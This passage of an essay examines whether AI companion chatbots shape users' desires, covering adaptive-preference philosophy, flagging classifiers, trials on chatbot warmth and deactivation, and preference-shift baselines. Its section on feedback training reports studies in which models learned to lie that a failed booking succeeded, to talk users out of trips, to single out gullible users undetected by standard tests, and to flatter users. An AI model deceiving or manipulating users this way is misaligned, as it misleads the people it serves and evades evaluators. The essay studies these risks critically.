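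This reply is circular if the only sign of adaptation is that disabled people are content with something the opponents consider bad, because whether it is bad is the point in dispute. Barnes thinks we are not justified in diagnosing adaptive preferences behind most of this testimony. She calls dismissing it this way testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. The consequences can be severe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to the denial of life-saving treatment to infants with Down syndrome and other significant disabilities.

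Barnes says "most", so she leaves room for exceptions. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, likewise rejects only blanket claims that adaptation has distorted disabled people's assessments of their own wellbeing. He argues that neither autonomy-based nor wellbeing-based accounts of adaptive preference support such claims, so an observer has to consider people one at a time.

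A company that inferred adaptation just because Greta is content without friends would be making the same circular argument. It would need other evidence, such as her history. Even then, she knows better than anyone how her evenings feel, though her word should carry less weight on how they would have felt if she had never opened the app.

### Nussbaum's replies

Nussbaum can point out that her critics make such judgments too. She argues that anyone who defends universal norms must treat some things people desire as more central than others. Narayan supports policies that protect women from coercion and give them access to education and employment, and presumably she would not withdraw those policies from a village where most women said they were content.

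Nussbaum answers Mahmood that the political goal is capability, so Amal may be as shy as she likes, provided that she could live otherwise. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect on it critically. Amal seems to have done this when she worked out what the verse required of her. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the core of Nussbaum's theory as a free person who constructs her own way of life, whereas the women in the mosques aim to submit to God's will. Nussbaum has conceded that her idea of choice is not neutral, which matters in this case.

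Nussbaum can reply to Jaggar that she no longer regards the list as fixed, and that she would replace mistaken intuitions with those of people who have varied experience and have tested their views against competing ones. This improves on trusting whoever wrote the list, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since somebody still has to pick the experienced people.

Jessica Begon offers capability theorists a response to Barnes in *Disability, rationality, and justice*. She distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's wellbeing from preferences that are a poor guide to what justice requires, and argues that only the first kind are irrational. For example, a wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well but underestimate what her town owes her. The council should build a ramp, and it can do so without disputing her view of her own life.

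### Asking the person

Serene Khader tries to let outsiders judge that a preference is adaptive without giving them the final say. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she accepts that people with adaptive preferences may have distorted values, but denies that this undermines their claim to help design any intervention in their lives. She calls her view deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it relies on a conception of flourishing that does not depend on what people currently want, and deliberative because the people concerned help decide what to do.

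For example, a nurse at Greta's workplace might hear her say that she is finished with people. The nurse suspects an adaptive preference, but treats the suspicion as a reason to talk to Greta, not as a finding. She asks how Greta spends her week, and Greta tells her about the night shifts and the sleep she would lose by going out for an evening.

The nurse now knows that Greta is protecting her health in a way that harms her social life. This is a trade-off between two parts of flourishing, which Khader warns outsiders not to treat as a single quantity. The two discuss what might help, such as a month of day shifts or a breakfast group for night workers. Greta also says that she likes the chatbot because it asks about her day and nobody else does, which the nurse had not considered. Greta can turn down every suggestion, and if she does, the nurse leaves her alone.

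The method has two weaknesses. If Greta's indifference to friends results from adaptation, it may also be why she refuses, so the people who have adapted most thoroughly may get the least help. Greta also may not feel free to refuse, because the nurse works for her employer. Khader developed the method for aid workers, who are in a similar position because they usually control money that the people they talk to need.

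### Judging from conversation logs

Suppose the chatbot company uses a language model to review conversations and flag users whose desires seem to have adapted. The model has only the text. If Greta never mentioned her shifts, the model can't identify the trade-off that the nurse found by asking one question, and it is likely to misclassify a scheduling problem as a change in her character.

The text is also easy to misread. If a Pirzada woman typed that she was a frog in a well, a model might rate her self-worth as low. If she typed that she felt undressed without her burqa, the same model might classify her as a dupe. If Amal used an assistant to practise speaking modestly, her log would show an outspoken user becoming more deferential every month. Unless she explained why, it would look the same as the log of a woman whose husband was wearing her down.

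Cultural bias makes such errors more likely for some users than for others. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put questions from international values surveys to five of OpenAI's models, and the answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as a person from a particular country brought their answers closer to the local ones for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. Developers should not rely on this remedy, because Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural values shifted with the format of the questions, and that they behaved erratically when prompted to take a particular culture's perspective.

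Neither study tested whether models misjudge users' wellbeing, and companies have since released newer models. But a model that leans towards one region's values may well treat a woman as a victim if she lets her parents choose her husband. Narayan knew women in India who agreed to arranged marriages with a fairly clear idea of what they were accepting and why. A model's errors may also be less consistent than a human's prejudices, which would make them harder to correct.

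The company also has a stake in the diagnosis. If it finds that its product has made thousands of people indifferent to friendship, it may lose customers or face lawsuits, so it has a reason to make the criteria for a diagnosis very strict. But if it changed the chatbot's personality and users protested, it would benefit from the diagnosis, because it could attribute the protest to unhealthy attachment and ignore it. Barnes's complaint would then apply directly, because the company would be using a theory about its users to avoid listening to them.

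Greta may never learn that the company has flagged her, because the chatbot might just end conversations sooner or keep suggesting that she join a club. When the state bans veils, women at least know about the ban and can argue against it. If Greta did find out and objected, the company could treat her objection as further evidence that she had adapted. To give her a real appeal, the company would have to specify in advance what evidence would show that she had not.

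### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when the trait being detected is rare. Suppose the company has 100,000 users, and 2% of them have an adaptive preference that matters. The classifier flags 90% of the people who have such a preference (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
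|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 people the classifier flags, 4,900 (73%) do not have the condition, even though it is right about 95% of users overall. So few users have the condition that the 90% of them it correctly flags are outnumbered by the 5% of everyone else it wrongly flags. To be right about at least half of those it flags, it would need a specificity of just over 98%.

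The result is worse for people whose writing the model often misinterprets. Suppose its specificity is only 85% for 10,000 of the users. If 2% of them have the condition, the model correctly flags 180 people and wrongly flags 1,470, so about nine in ten of its flags are wrong. The company would not notice this if it checked only the average across all users.

These figures also depend on somebody knowing who really has the condition. In practice, the company would pay people to label a sample of conversations and then measure how often the classifier's labels matched theirs. If the labellers thought that any woman who defers to her father has adapted, the classifier would score well by labelling every such woman that way. This is Jaggar's problem again, since a high accuracy score would show only that the classifier's labels match the judgment of the people the company chose to trust.

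### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to treat a flag as a reason to ask the person, as Khader would. If trained interviewers spoke to all 6,700 flagged people, and were as accurate as the classifier but made independent mistakes, they would confirm 1,620 of the 1,800 true cases and wrongly confirm 245 of the 4,900 false ones. About 87% of the confirmed diagnoses would then be right. At half an hour each, the interviews would take 3,350 hours. Together, the classifier and the interviewers would miss 380 of the 2,000 people who have the condition. Having the chatbot conduct the interviews would be cheaper, but a model that did both jobs would probably repeat many of its own mistakes.

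The company could also tell people that it has flagged them, explain why, and let them reply to someone who can remove the flag. Barnes's argument suggests that the reply should count as evidence, not merely as feedback. But 4,900 people would then learn that the company had wrongly suspected them of not knowing their own minds, and some would find this insulting or frightening.

Outside reviewers would reduce the conflict of interest if the company could not choose them or dismiss them for finding too many cases. But they would have to read intimate conversations, so more strangers would know about Greta's evenings. Checking error rates separately for each culture or religion, or for disabled users, would also reduce privacy, because the company would first have to find out who belongs to which group.

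Alternatively, the company could follow Begon and ask what it owes every user, without diagnosing individuals. It could, for example, remove chatbot messages that play on guilt when people try to log off. It wouldn't have to judge whether Greta is right to give up on friends, and it couldn't wrongly flag anyone. However, somebody who needs more than these changes would get no extra help.

These safeguards all leave open who decides which capabilities matter. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Envisioning Communities* that the communities an AI project affects should decide. In their PACT framework, researchers work with community members as partners, give priority to their input throughout the project, and use the capabilities approach to guide the discussion. They note that an earlier proposal for AI in health care relied on Nussbaum's list and did not ask patients which capabilities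 they wanted. They also respond to the criticism that the capabilities approach neglects power, arguing that what people have a real opportunity to do is itself a kind of power and depends on institutions and relations between groups.

Participation takes time and money, and the participants may disagree. The Egyptian secularists whom Mahmood describes value female modesty as much as the women in the mosques do, but they deny that it requires a veil. A developer who consulted only one side would get a clear answer but would be wrong to call it the community's. The participants' preferences may also have adapted. Bondi and colleagues object to relying on people's preferences because those preferences depend on circumstances, but so does what people say on a panel. Khader thinks such people should take part anyway, which seems right, but it means participation can't guarantee a good list.

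PACT also suits a village or a clinic better than a companion app, whose users may live in fifty countries and have never met. The company could recruit a panel of users, but the people it most needs to hear from are likely to be underrepresented, because someone in Greta's position turns invitations down.

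## Finding out whether the system changed what people want

Calling Greta's indifference to friends an AI-shaped desire implies that she would want friends more if she had never used the chatbot, which nobody can observe. The company's eight months of logs show her sessions getting longer, but there are several possible explanations. The chatbot may have weakened her interest in people, or her night shifts may have weakened it and the chatbot then filled the empty evenings. Or she may want friends as much as ever, and talk to the chatbot because it is available when she is awake.

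A larger collection of logs has the same problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may keep people talking, or people who have settled in for a long conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

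Let Y(1) be how strongly a person wants something after using a system, and Y(0) how strongly they would have wanted it otherwise. The system's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which researchers can't observe because only one of the two ever happens. They can estimate the average effect by comparing groups. If a company tosses a coin for each of 2,000 new users to decide who gets a chatbot, night workers and lonely people will end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. The difference between the groups' averages then estimates the chatbot's average effect.

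### A changed want or a better product

Random assignment shows that a system caused a difference, but not that the difference is in what people want. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot (one that affirms the user's views), a neutral one or a challenging one, or to use no chatbot. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller than in the neutral group, a small effect.

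However, each group was rating its own chatbot. If half of a town tries a good café and half tries a bad one, the first half will be keener to go back, even though nobody's taste in coffee has changed. The gap also appeared early and stayed about the same size, which fits people judging the product better than it fits a slow change in desire. And when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three chatbots for three turns each, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Many people therefore like being agreed with before any long exposure.

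One result avoids the café problem because everyone rated the same kind of thing. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. People who are less satisfied with their friends might come to want them less, but the trial did not follow anyone long enough to find out.

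### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The most informative trial so far asked people about AI companionship in general, and varied the dose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, began with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings anyone can inspect and alter. Such a model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected pairs of answers to the same message, one that tried to build a relationship and one that avoided doing so, and used them to train a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the activations:

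new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = +1 the chatbot jokes, expresses emotion and claims to have had personal experiences. At λ = 0 it behaves as usual, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. A written instruction to be warm would have been easier, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through the conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only been given instructions.

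The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults and assigned each to one of five values of λ, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

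Kirk and colleagues wanted to separate liking from wanting, a distinction from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting is the drive to seek it out. They usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette she will barely enjoy. The trial measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging each conversation was. The main measure of wanting was separation distress, which people reported each Friday by rating the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

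The table compares the warm chatbots (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). Differences are in points out of 100, except for the last two rows, which are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Yes |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Yes |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Yes |
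| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | Yes, narrowly |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Yes |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | No |
| Social health | +0.04 | No |

Liking and wanting diverged over the month. In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Slightly over half of the narrowing came from higher ratings for the cold chatbots, and the rest from lower ratings for the warm ones. Meanwhile, separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access.

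Participants felt less understood by the AI each week, especially with the warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues argue that this distinguishes their attachment from that in a good relationship. In many good marriages the thrill also fades as attachment grows, but the partners come to feel better understood. The month of conversations had no detectable effect on people's health, and the estimates are fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval for emotional health from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations lower) than those who discussed policy. Memory of past conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

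The intention to seek AI companionship is the best candidate for an AI-shaped desire, because the survey question measuring it does not mention the assigned chatbot. But the comparison is between warm and cold chatbots, so the warm ones may have increased the desire or the cold ones may have put people off. After a single session, warmth made no significant difference to people's intentions a month later, which suggests that any effect needs repetition. People who had used a chatbot all month also reported stronger intentions than people who had used one once, but this comparison is only suggestive because people were not randomised between the two studies.

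Attachment and the desire for companionship peaked at a steering dose of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers also scored 100 models, and the median one released in 2025 matched λ = 0.28. Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, so the trial cannot separate the effect of friendliness from that of flattery.

At the end, participants could spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. This was the only measure of attachment that required them to give something up. On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones.

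Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of individual participants, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that giving people a warm chatbot instead of a cold one leads to one extra case for every 23 people, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discusses emotional topics and the cold one discusses policy. The first estimate implies that the share of people showing the pattern rises from about 21% to 25%. So roughly five out of six people who showed it with a warm chatbot would have shown it with a cold one too, and a company that saw it in Greta's ratings could not conclude that its chatbot's warmth was the cause.

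### Taking the assistant away

Most people who matter to a developer already use the product, so it is too late to measure what they wanted before they started using it. The developer can instead ask some of them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Most participants were not in Greta's position, as 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

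Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also reported more in-person interactions (0.18) and social support (0.10). They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, although the difference between the groups grew over the fortnight. Emotional state, general wellbeing and hours worked did not differ significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. It was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but was unrelated to their usual daily time with AI.

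There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Zhao and colleagues sized the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3, but the effects they found were smaller. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI may have expected to feel more sociable. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the main trial's final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, which could bias the comparison if lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group. Weighting the results to correct for this gave similar estimates. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 81% had fully abstained.

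Even if we take the results at face value, they concern social contact, and the trial did not measure how much people wanted it. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas because they could no longer ask ChatGPT. A man who phones his sister about a recipe may have wanted to talk to her all along, or may only have wanted the recipe. In either case, ChatGPT had removed an occasion for contact without necessarily changing any preference. This suggests that a system can reduce people's social lives without changing what they want.

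The trial's closest measure of desire was what people did once they could use AI again. The two-week group reported using it less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The trial also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out anyone who valued AI more than that.

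### Why training on feedback can reward influence

These trials measure effects that a system has already had. We also have reason to expect some systems to learn to produce such effects during training, because rewarding a system for users' approval can reward it for changing what they approve of.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models. In one setting, simulated users asked for help with a problem such as a temptation to use drugs, and some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard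 tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change.

Another of their settings is closer to a case of created desire. Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and they gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot instead learned to put users off the trip, which would leave them no reason to complain about the missing ticket. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

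The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers had written some of them to be gullible. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has since reported results with real people. The team, at Meta, trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of which answers would get a heart emoji. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the ordinary one, though the increase was only from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%. It had also learned to say goodbye too often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Saying goodbye collected hearts, but there is no sign that it changed what anybody wanted.

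A similar problem arose with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes weakened the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but, as with the video feed, a longer horizon can also strengthen the incentive to change people's tastes.

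The more recent *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) did optimise for a long-term outcome, whether people come back. The researchers mostly work at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. In simulated conversations, rewarding the chatbot only for getting users to agree with it produced 95% of the predicted gain in return rates achieved with the full mix of signals. Signs of distress also fell when the chatbot pursued agreement and other signs of approval, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less and were not better off. The company deployed a version trained on the full mix, and more people returned in a live randomised test.

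That test shows the new version caused people to come back. They may have come back because it helped them, or because it made them want its company. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody benefits from a mental health chatbot they have stopped using, and cite evidence that people who use Ash more improve more. But they did not measure symptoms in the live test, and we cannot tell from the return rate alone which explanation is right.

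Training for engagement can also fail to increase it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes social chatbots that their developers improved over many versions. For one version, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new chatbot higher in over 70% of comparisons, but real engagement fell. An incentive to influence people is therefore a reason to run a trial, but it doesn't determine the result.

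### A protocol for a developer

To find out whether Greta's chatbot reduces people's desire for friends, the company that makes it could run the following trial with new users who agree to take part.

Before anyone opens the app, the company should ask how much they want to see friends, how they would spend a free evening, and whether they have friends nearby and the time to meet them. None of these questions should mention the chatbot. The company should also ask which changes in themselves they would regret, and publish in advance which results it would count as evidence that their desires had changed.

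It should then randomise people between at least four groups: the ordinary chatbot, a less warm one, a single session, and a waiting list with no chatbot. The waiting list would show whether warmth increases a desire or coldness reduces it, which Kirk and colleagues could not establish. It should also add an intermediate version, because the strongest one may not have the strongest effect. A company that can't steer its model's activations can vary a feature such as voice instead. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial that did this, in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with an emotionally engaging voice.

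The groups need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. That is about 390 for a difference of 0.2 and 1,570 for a difference of 0.1. Adjusting for people's earlier answers cuts these numbers by about half if the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7.

During the trial, the company should record liking after each session and wanting once a week. It should repeat the questions about friends and sometimes offer a real choice, such as between a voucher for a meal with somebody and an extra month of the app. It should keep asking about shifts and invitations, since a change in someone's options can look like a change in their desires. For a writing assistant, it would also have to test whether users such as Ivo can still write unaided.

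Afterwards, everyone should stop using the chatbot for two weeks, with support for anyone who finds this hard. They should answer the questions again at the end of the break and a month later. The company should then tell people what it found and ask whether they stand by their current desires, which is roughly Colburn's test for covert influence. It should also try to survey those who dropped out.

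| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Desire for friends falls with the chatbot but not on the waiting list, and the gap grows with exposure | The chatbot shaped the desire |
| Desire for friends falls equally in every group | Something else caused it, such as winter or the job |
| People rate one version higher from the first day, but their answers about friends do not change | They prefer that product, and their other desires are the same |
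| Wanting rises and liking falls more with the warm chatbot than with the others | The chatbot is creating a craving |
| During the break people see friends more, but want to no more than before | The chatbot had displaced contact, not changed the desire |
| Desire for friends recovers during the break, more than it changes on the waiting list | The chatbot had been suppressing it |
| Desire for friends stays lower than on the waiting list a month later | The change may be lasting |

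The company should compare the spread of answers as well as the averages, since a chatbot that made sociable people more sociable and solitary people more solitary might change only the spread.

A trial estimates effects on groups, so none of this would prove what happened to Greta. If she agreed, the company could turn the chatbot on for some fortnights and off for others, in random order, and ask her the same questions each time. If her interest in people returned whenever the chatbot was off, that would be good evidence that the chatbot was responsible for the loss. If her interest never returned, the chatbot might have changed her permanently or had nothing to do with it. Nobody asked her these questions before she downloaded the app, and her answers would have helped to decide between those two explanations.

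## Choosing between a natural-shift baseline and objective goods

Suppose the company runs this trial and finds that its chatbot weakens people's desire for friends. It must still decide whether the change is bad, since good teachers also change what people want. It could compare people's preferences with a natural-shift baseline, an estimate of how they would have changed without the chatbot's influence. Or it could ask whether the change leaves people better off, judged by a list of objective goods or by what they are able to do and be.

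### Simulating a recommender before anyone uses it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a baseline of this kind. They want designers to predict how a new recommender would change people before they release it, in four steps:

1. Collect logs from earlier recommenders, showing which items each person saw and which they chose.
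2. Train a neural network to estimate people's preferences from their history, so that the estimates predict their next choices. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and the researchers use a version of the Boltzmann formula.
3. Have the new recommender pick items for a simulated person, use the network to predict what the person chooses, add that choice to the history, and repeat.
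4. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust.

The crudest definition of a safe shift allows no change, so any departure from a person's starting preferences is suspect. The researchers also use the changes that would occur if people saw items picked at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would know how a person's tastes would develop if that person could survey everything available and had full control over the process. Nobody has data on such a person, but random picks at least remove the recommender's control over what people see.

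They measure the distance between the two sets of preferences like this:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

- uₜ lists how much the person likes each topic at step t if they use the new recommender.
- sₜ lists how much they would like each topic at step t under the safe shift.
- xₜ is the item they choose at step t from what the new recommender offers, described by how much of each topic it contains.
- The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives the item's value to the person.
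- E takes the average over the different ways things might go, and Σₜ adds up the steps.

Suppose a feed shows history and angry political clips, and a viewer's preferences are written as a pair of weights in that order. Her preferences are (0.2, 0.8) after using the feed and would have been (0.5, 0.5) under the baseline. A political clip is (0, 1), so it is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.5 under the baseline. The gap is 0.3 per step, or 3 over ten steps.

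The gap depends on both what she watches and how much her preferences have changed. A programme that was half history and half politics, (0.5, 0.5), would be worth 0.5 to her under either set of preferences, so the gap would be zero even though her tastes had changed just as much. D therefore comes closer to measuring how much the feed gains from the change than how much she has changed. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could use a different measure.

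### What happened in the simulations

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. They designed these users to be more predictable when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could do better by pushing them towards those tastes. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured by three sets of preferences.

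| Recommender | Preferences it induced | Starting preferences | Preferences under random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises all three totals over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimised for long-term engagement achieved the most of it, but people would have found its recommendations worthless by their starting preferences. Rewarding it for all three totals corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, though a company might consider it significant.

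These recommenders learned by interacting directly with the simulated users. In practice, a company would have to train and test a recommender on its learned model of people. When Carroll and colleagues did this, their model estimated a combined score of 7.17 for the recommender that maximised only long-term engagement, when its true score was 3.36. The estimate for the recommender that maximised all three totals was close (15.15 against a true score of 15.52). The model still ranked the two correctly, but it made the engagement-only recommender look safer than it was.

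These results are some evidence that the method can work, if people behave like the simulated users. They don't show that real recommenders manipulate people, since the researchers chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. The researchers also judged the third recommender by the same totals they had trained it to maximise, so its high score isn't evidence that those totals measure what is good for anyone.

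### Where the baseline goes wrong

Suppose an AI assistant tells Jayamma what the men at the brick kiln earn, and she begins to want equal pay. Without the assistant, she would probably have gone on accepting her wages, so the company would have to count her new ambition as a suspect departure from the baseline, while an assistant that encouraged her to stay content would pass. The same problem arises when an earlier AI system has shaped the baseline. If Greta switched to a rival company's chatbot after eight months, she would arrive not wanting friends, and the new chatbot could keep her that way without causing any shift.

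The baseline also penalises learning. If the viewer in the example had come to love history instead of angry clips, and watched only history, D would still be 3. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some safe recommenders, because no list of safe shifts is complete. This may be acceptable for a video feed, but not for a tutor, whose pupils often hope to become more interested in the subject.

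Finally, it is hard to find anyone AI has not already influenced. A random recommender still draws on a catalogue, and if people have spent years making angry clips because earlier recommenders promoted them, random picks will include plenty of angry clips. For a chatbot, it isn't clear what the equivalent of random picks would be. A waiting list is better, but the people on it have used other AI systems, and so have their friends. If half of Greta's town already stayed in with a chatbot, people on the waiting list might lose interest in going out too, and the company would underestimate its own effect.

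### Which version of a person to serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers which preferences an AI system should satisfy when it can influence them. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would initially want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once converted he would want it always to show them.

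Most people side with the original Bob, but the numbers alone don't justify that choice. Suppose Bob is afraid of water and the system can persuade him to take swimming lessons. He might rate the first lesson at −100 and later ones at +100, and most of us would then side with the Bob who had learned to swim. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse our judgement while leaving the mathematics the same. We therefore need to know something about conspiracy theories and swimming to treat the two cases differently.

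The paper compares eight notions of alignment:

| What the system aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward: people's ratings at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward: how people rate everything at the end | The system can do anything that they will later approve of |
| Initial reward: how people would have rated everything at the start | It can lock people into their old preferences, or make them miserable |
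| Natural-shift reward: how people would have rated everything without the system's influence | It gives up on improving people's preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward: people's ratings at each moment, without altering how their preferences develop | The system may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward: the next rating only | It can reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
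| Privileged reward: ratings by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose the set, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD: only what every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

A system can push people away from the preferences it serves. The paper's example is Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will urge him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he is. The natural-shift baseline does not help, because without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

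ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. Under it, every version of a person that the system could bring about can veto any policy that version rates worse than having no system at all. From the remaining policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Both the Greta who wants friends and the Greta who doesn't might welcome help with her tax return, but they would disagree about whether the chatbot should encourage her to go out. In Bob's case, the original Bob vetoes any exposure to conspiracy theories, which leaves the system with nothing to do.

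The eight notions fail for the same reason. When the versions of a person disagree, a system that serves one of them can gain by acting against the others, and a system that acts only when they all agree can do very little. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either limit themselves to clear improvements or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it.

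Others have proposed looking at why a preference changed, or discussing the change with the person. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should account for legitimate changes in people's moral preferences but may ignore illegitimate ones. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) considers whether a personal AI adviser should stick to the values its user began with or follow the user's current aspirations. It recommends that the adviser reason with users and confront them with any conflict between their values, aspirations and behaviour. This might help Ivo, who used to write stories for pleasure and now says writing was always a chore. It would help Greta less if the chatbot had changed her values and aspirations along with her behaviour, because the adviser would then find little conflict between them.

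### Judging a change by what people gain or lose

An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good would ask whether Greta has lost it, while a capabilities theorist would ask whether she could still have friends if she chose to. Either could approve of swimming lessons and object to conspiracy theories without estimating what Bob would otherwise have wanted. To blame the system for any loss, they would still need to compare Greta's life with how it would have gone without the system, since her night shifts might have ended her friendships anyway. But they would be comparing lives rather than desires, and it is easier to find out whether someone has friends than how much she would have wanted them.

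The best-known objection to objective goods comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. In a 1986 passage quoted in Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, he argues that what is good for people must connect with what they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. He thinks a view that denies this is "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo imagines Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative and whose religion shames her. It would be wrong to insist that these things are good for her just because work, family and religion are good for most people.

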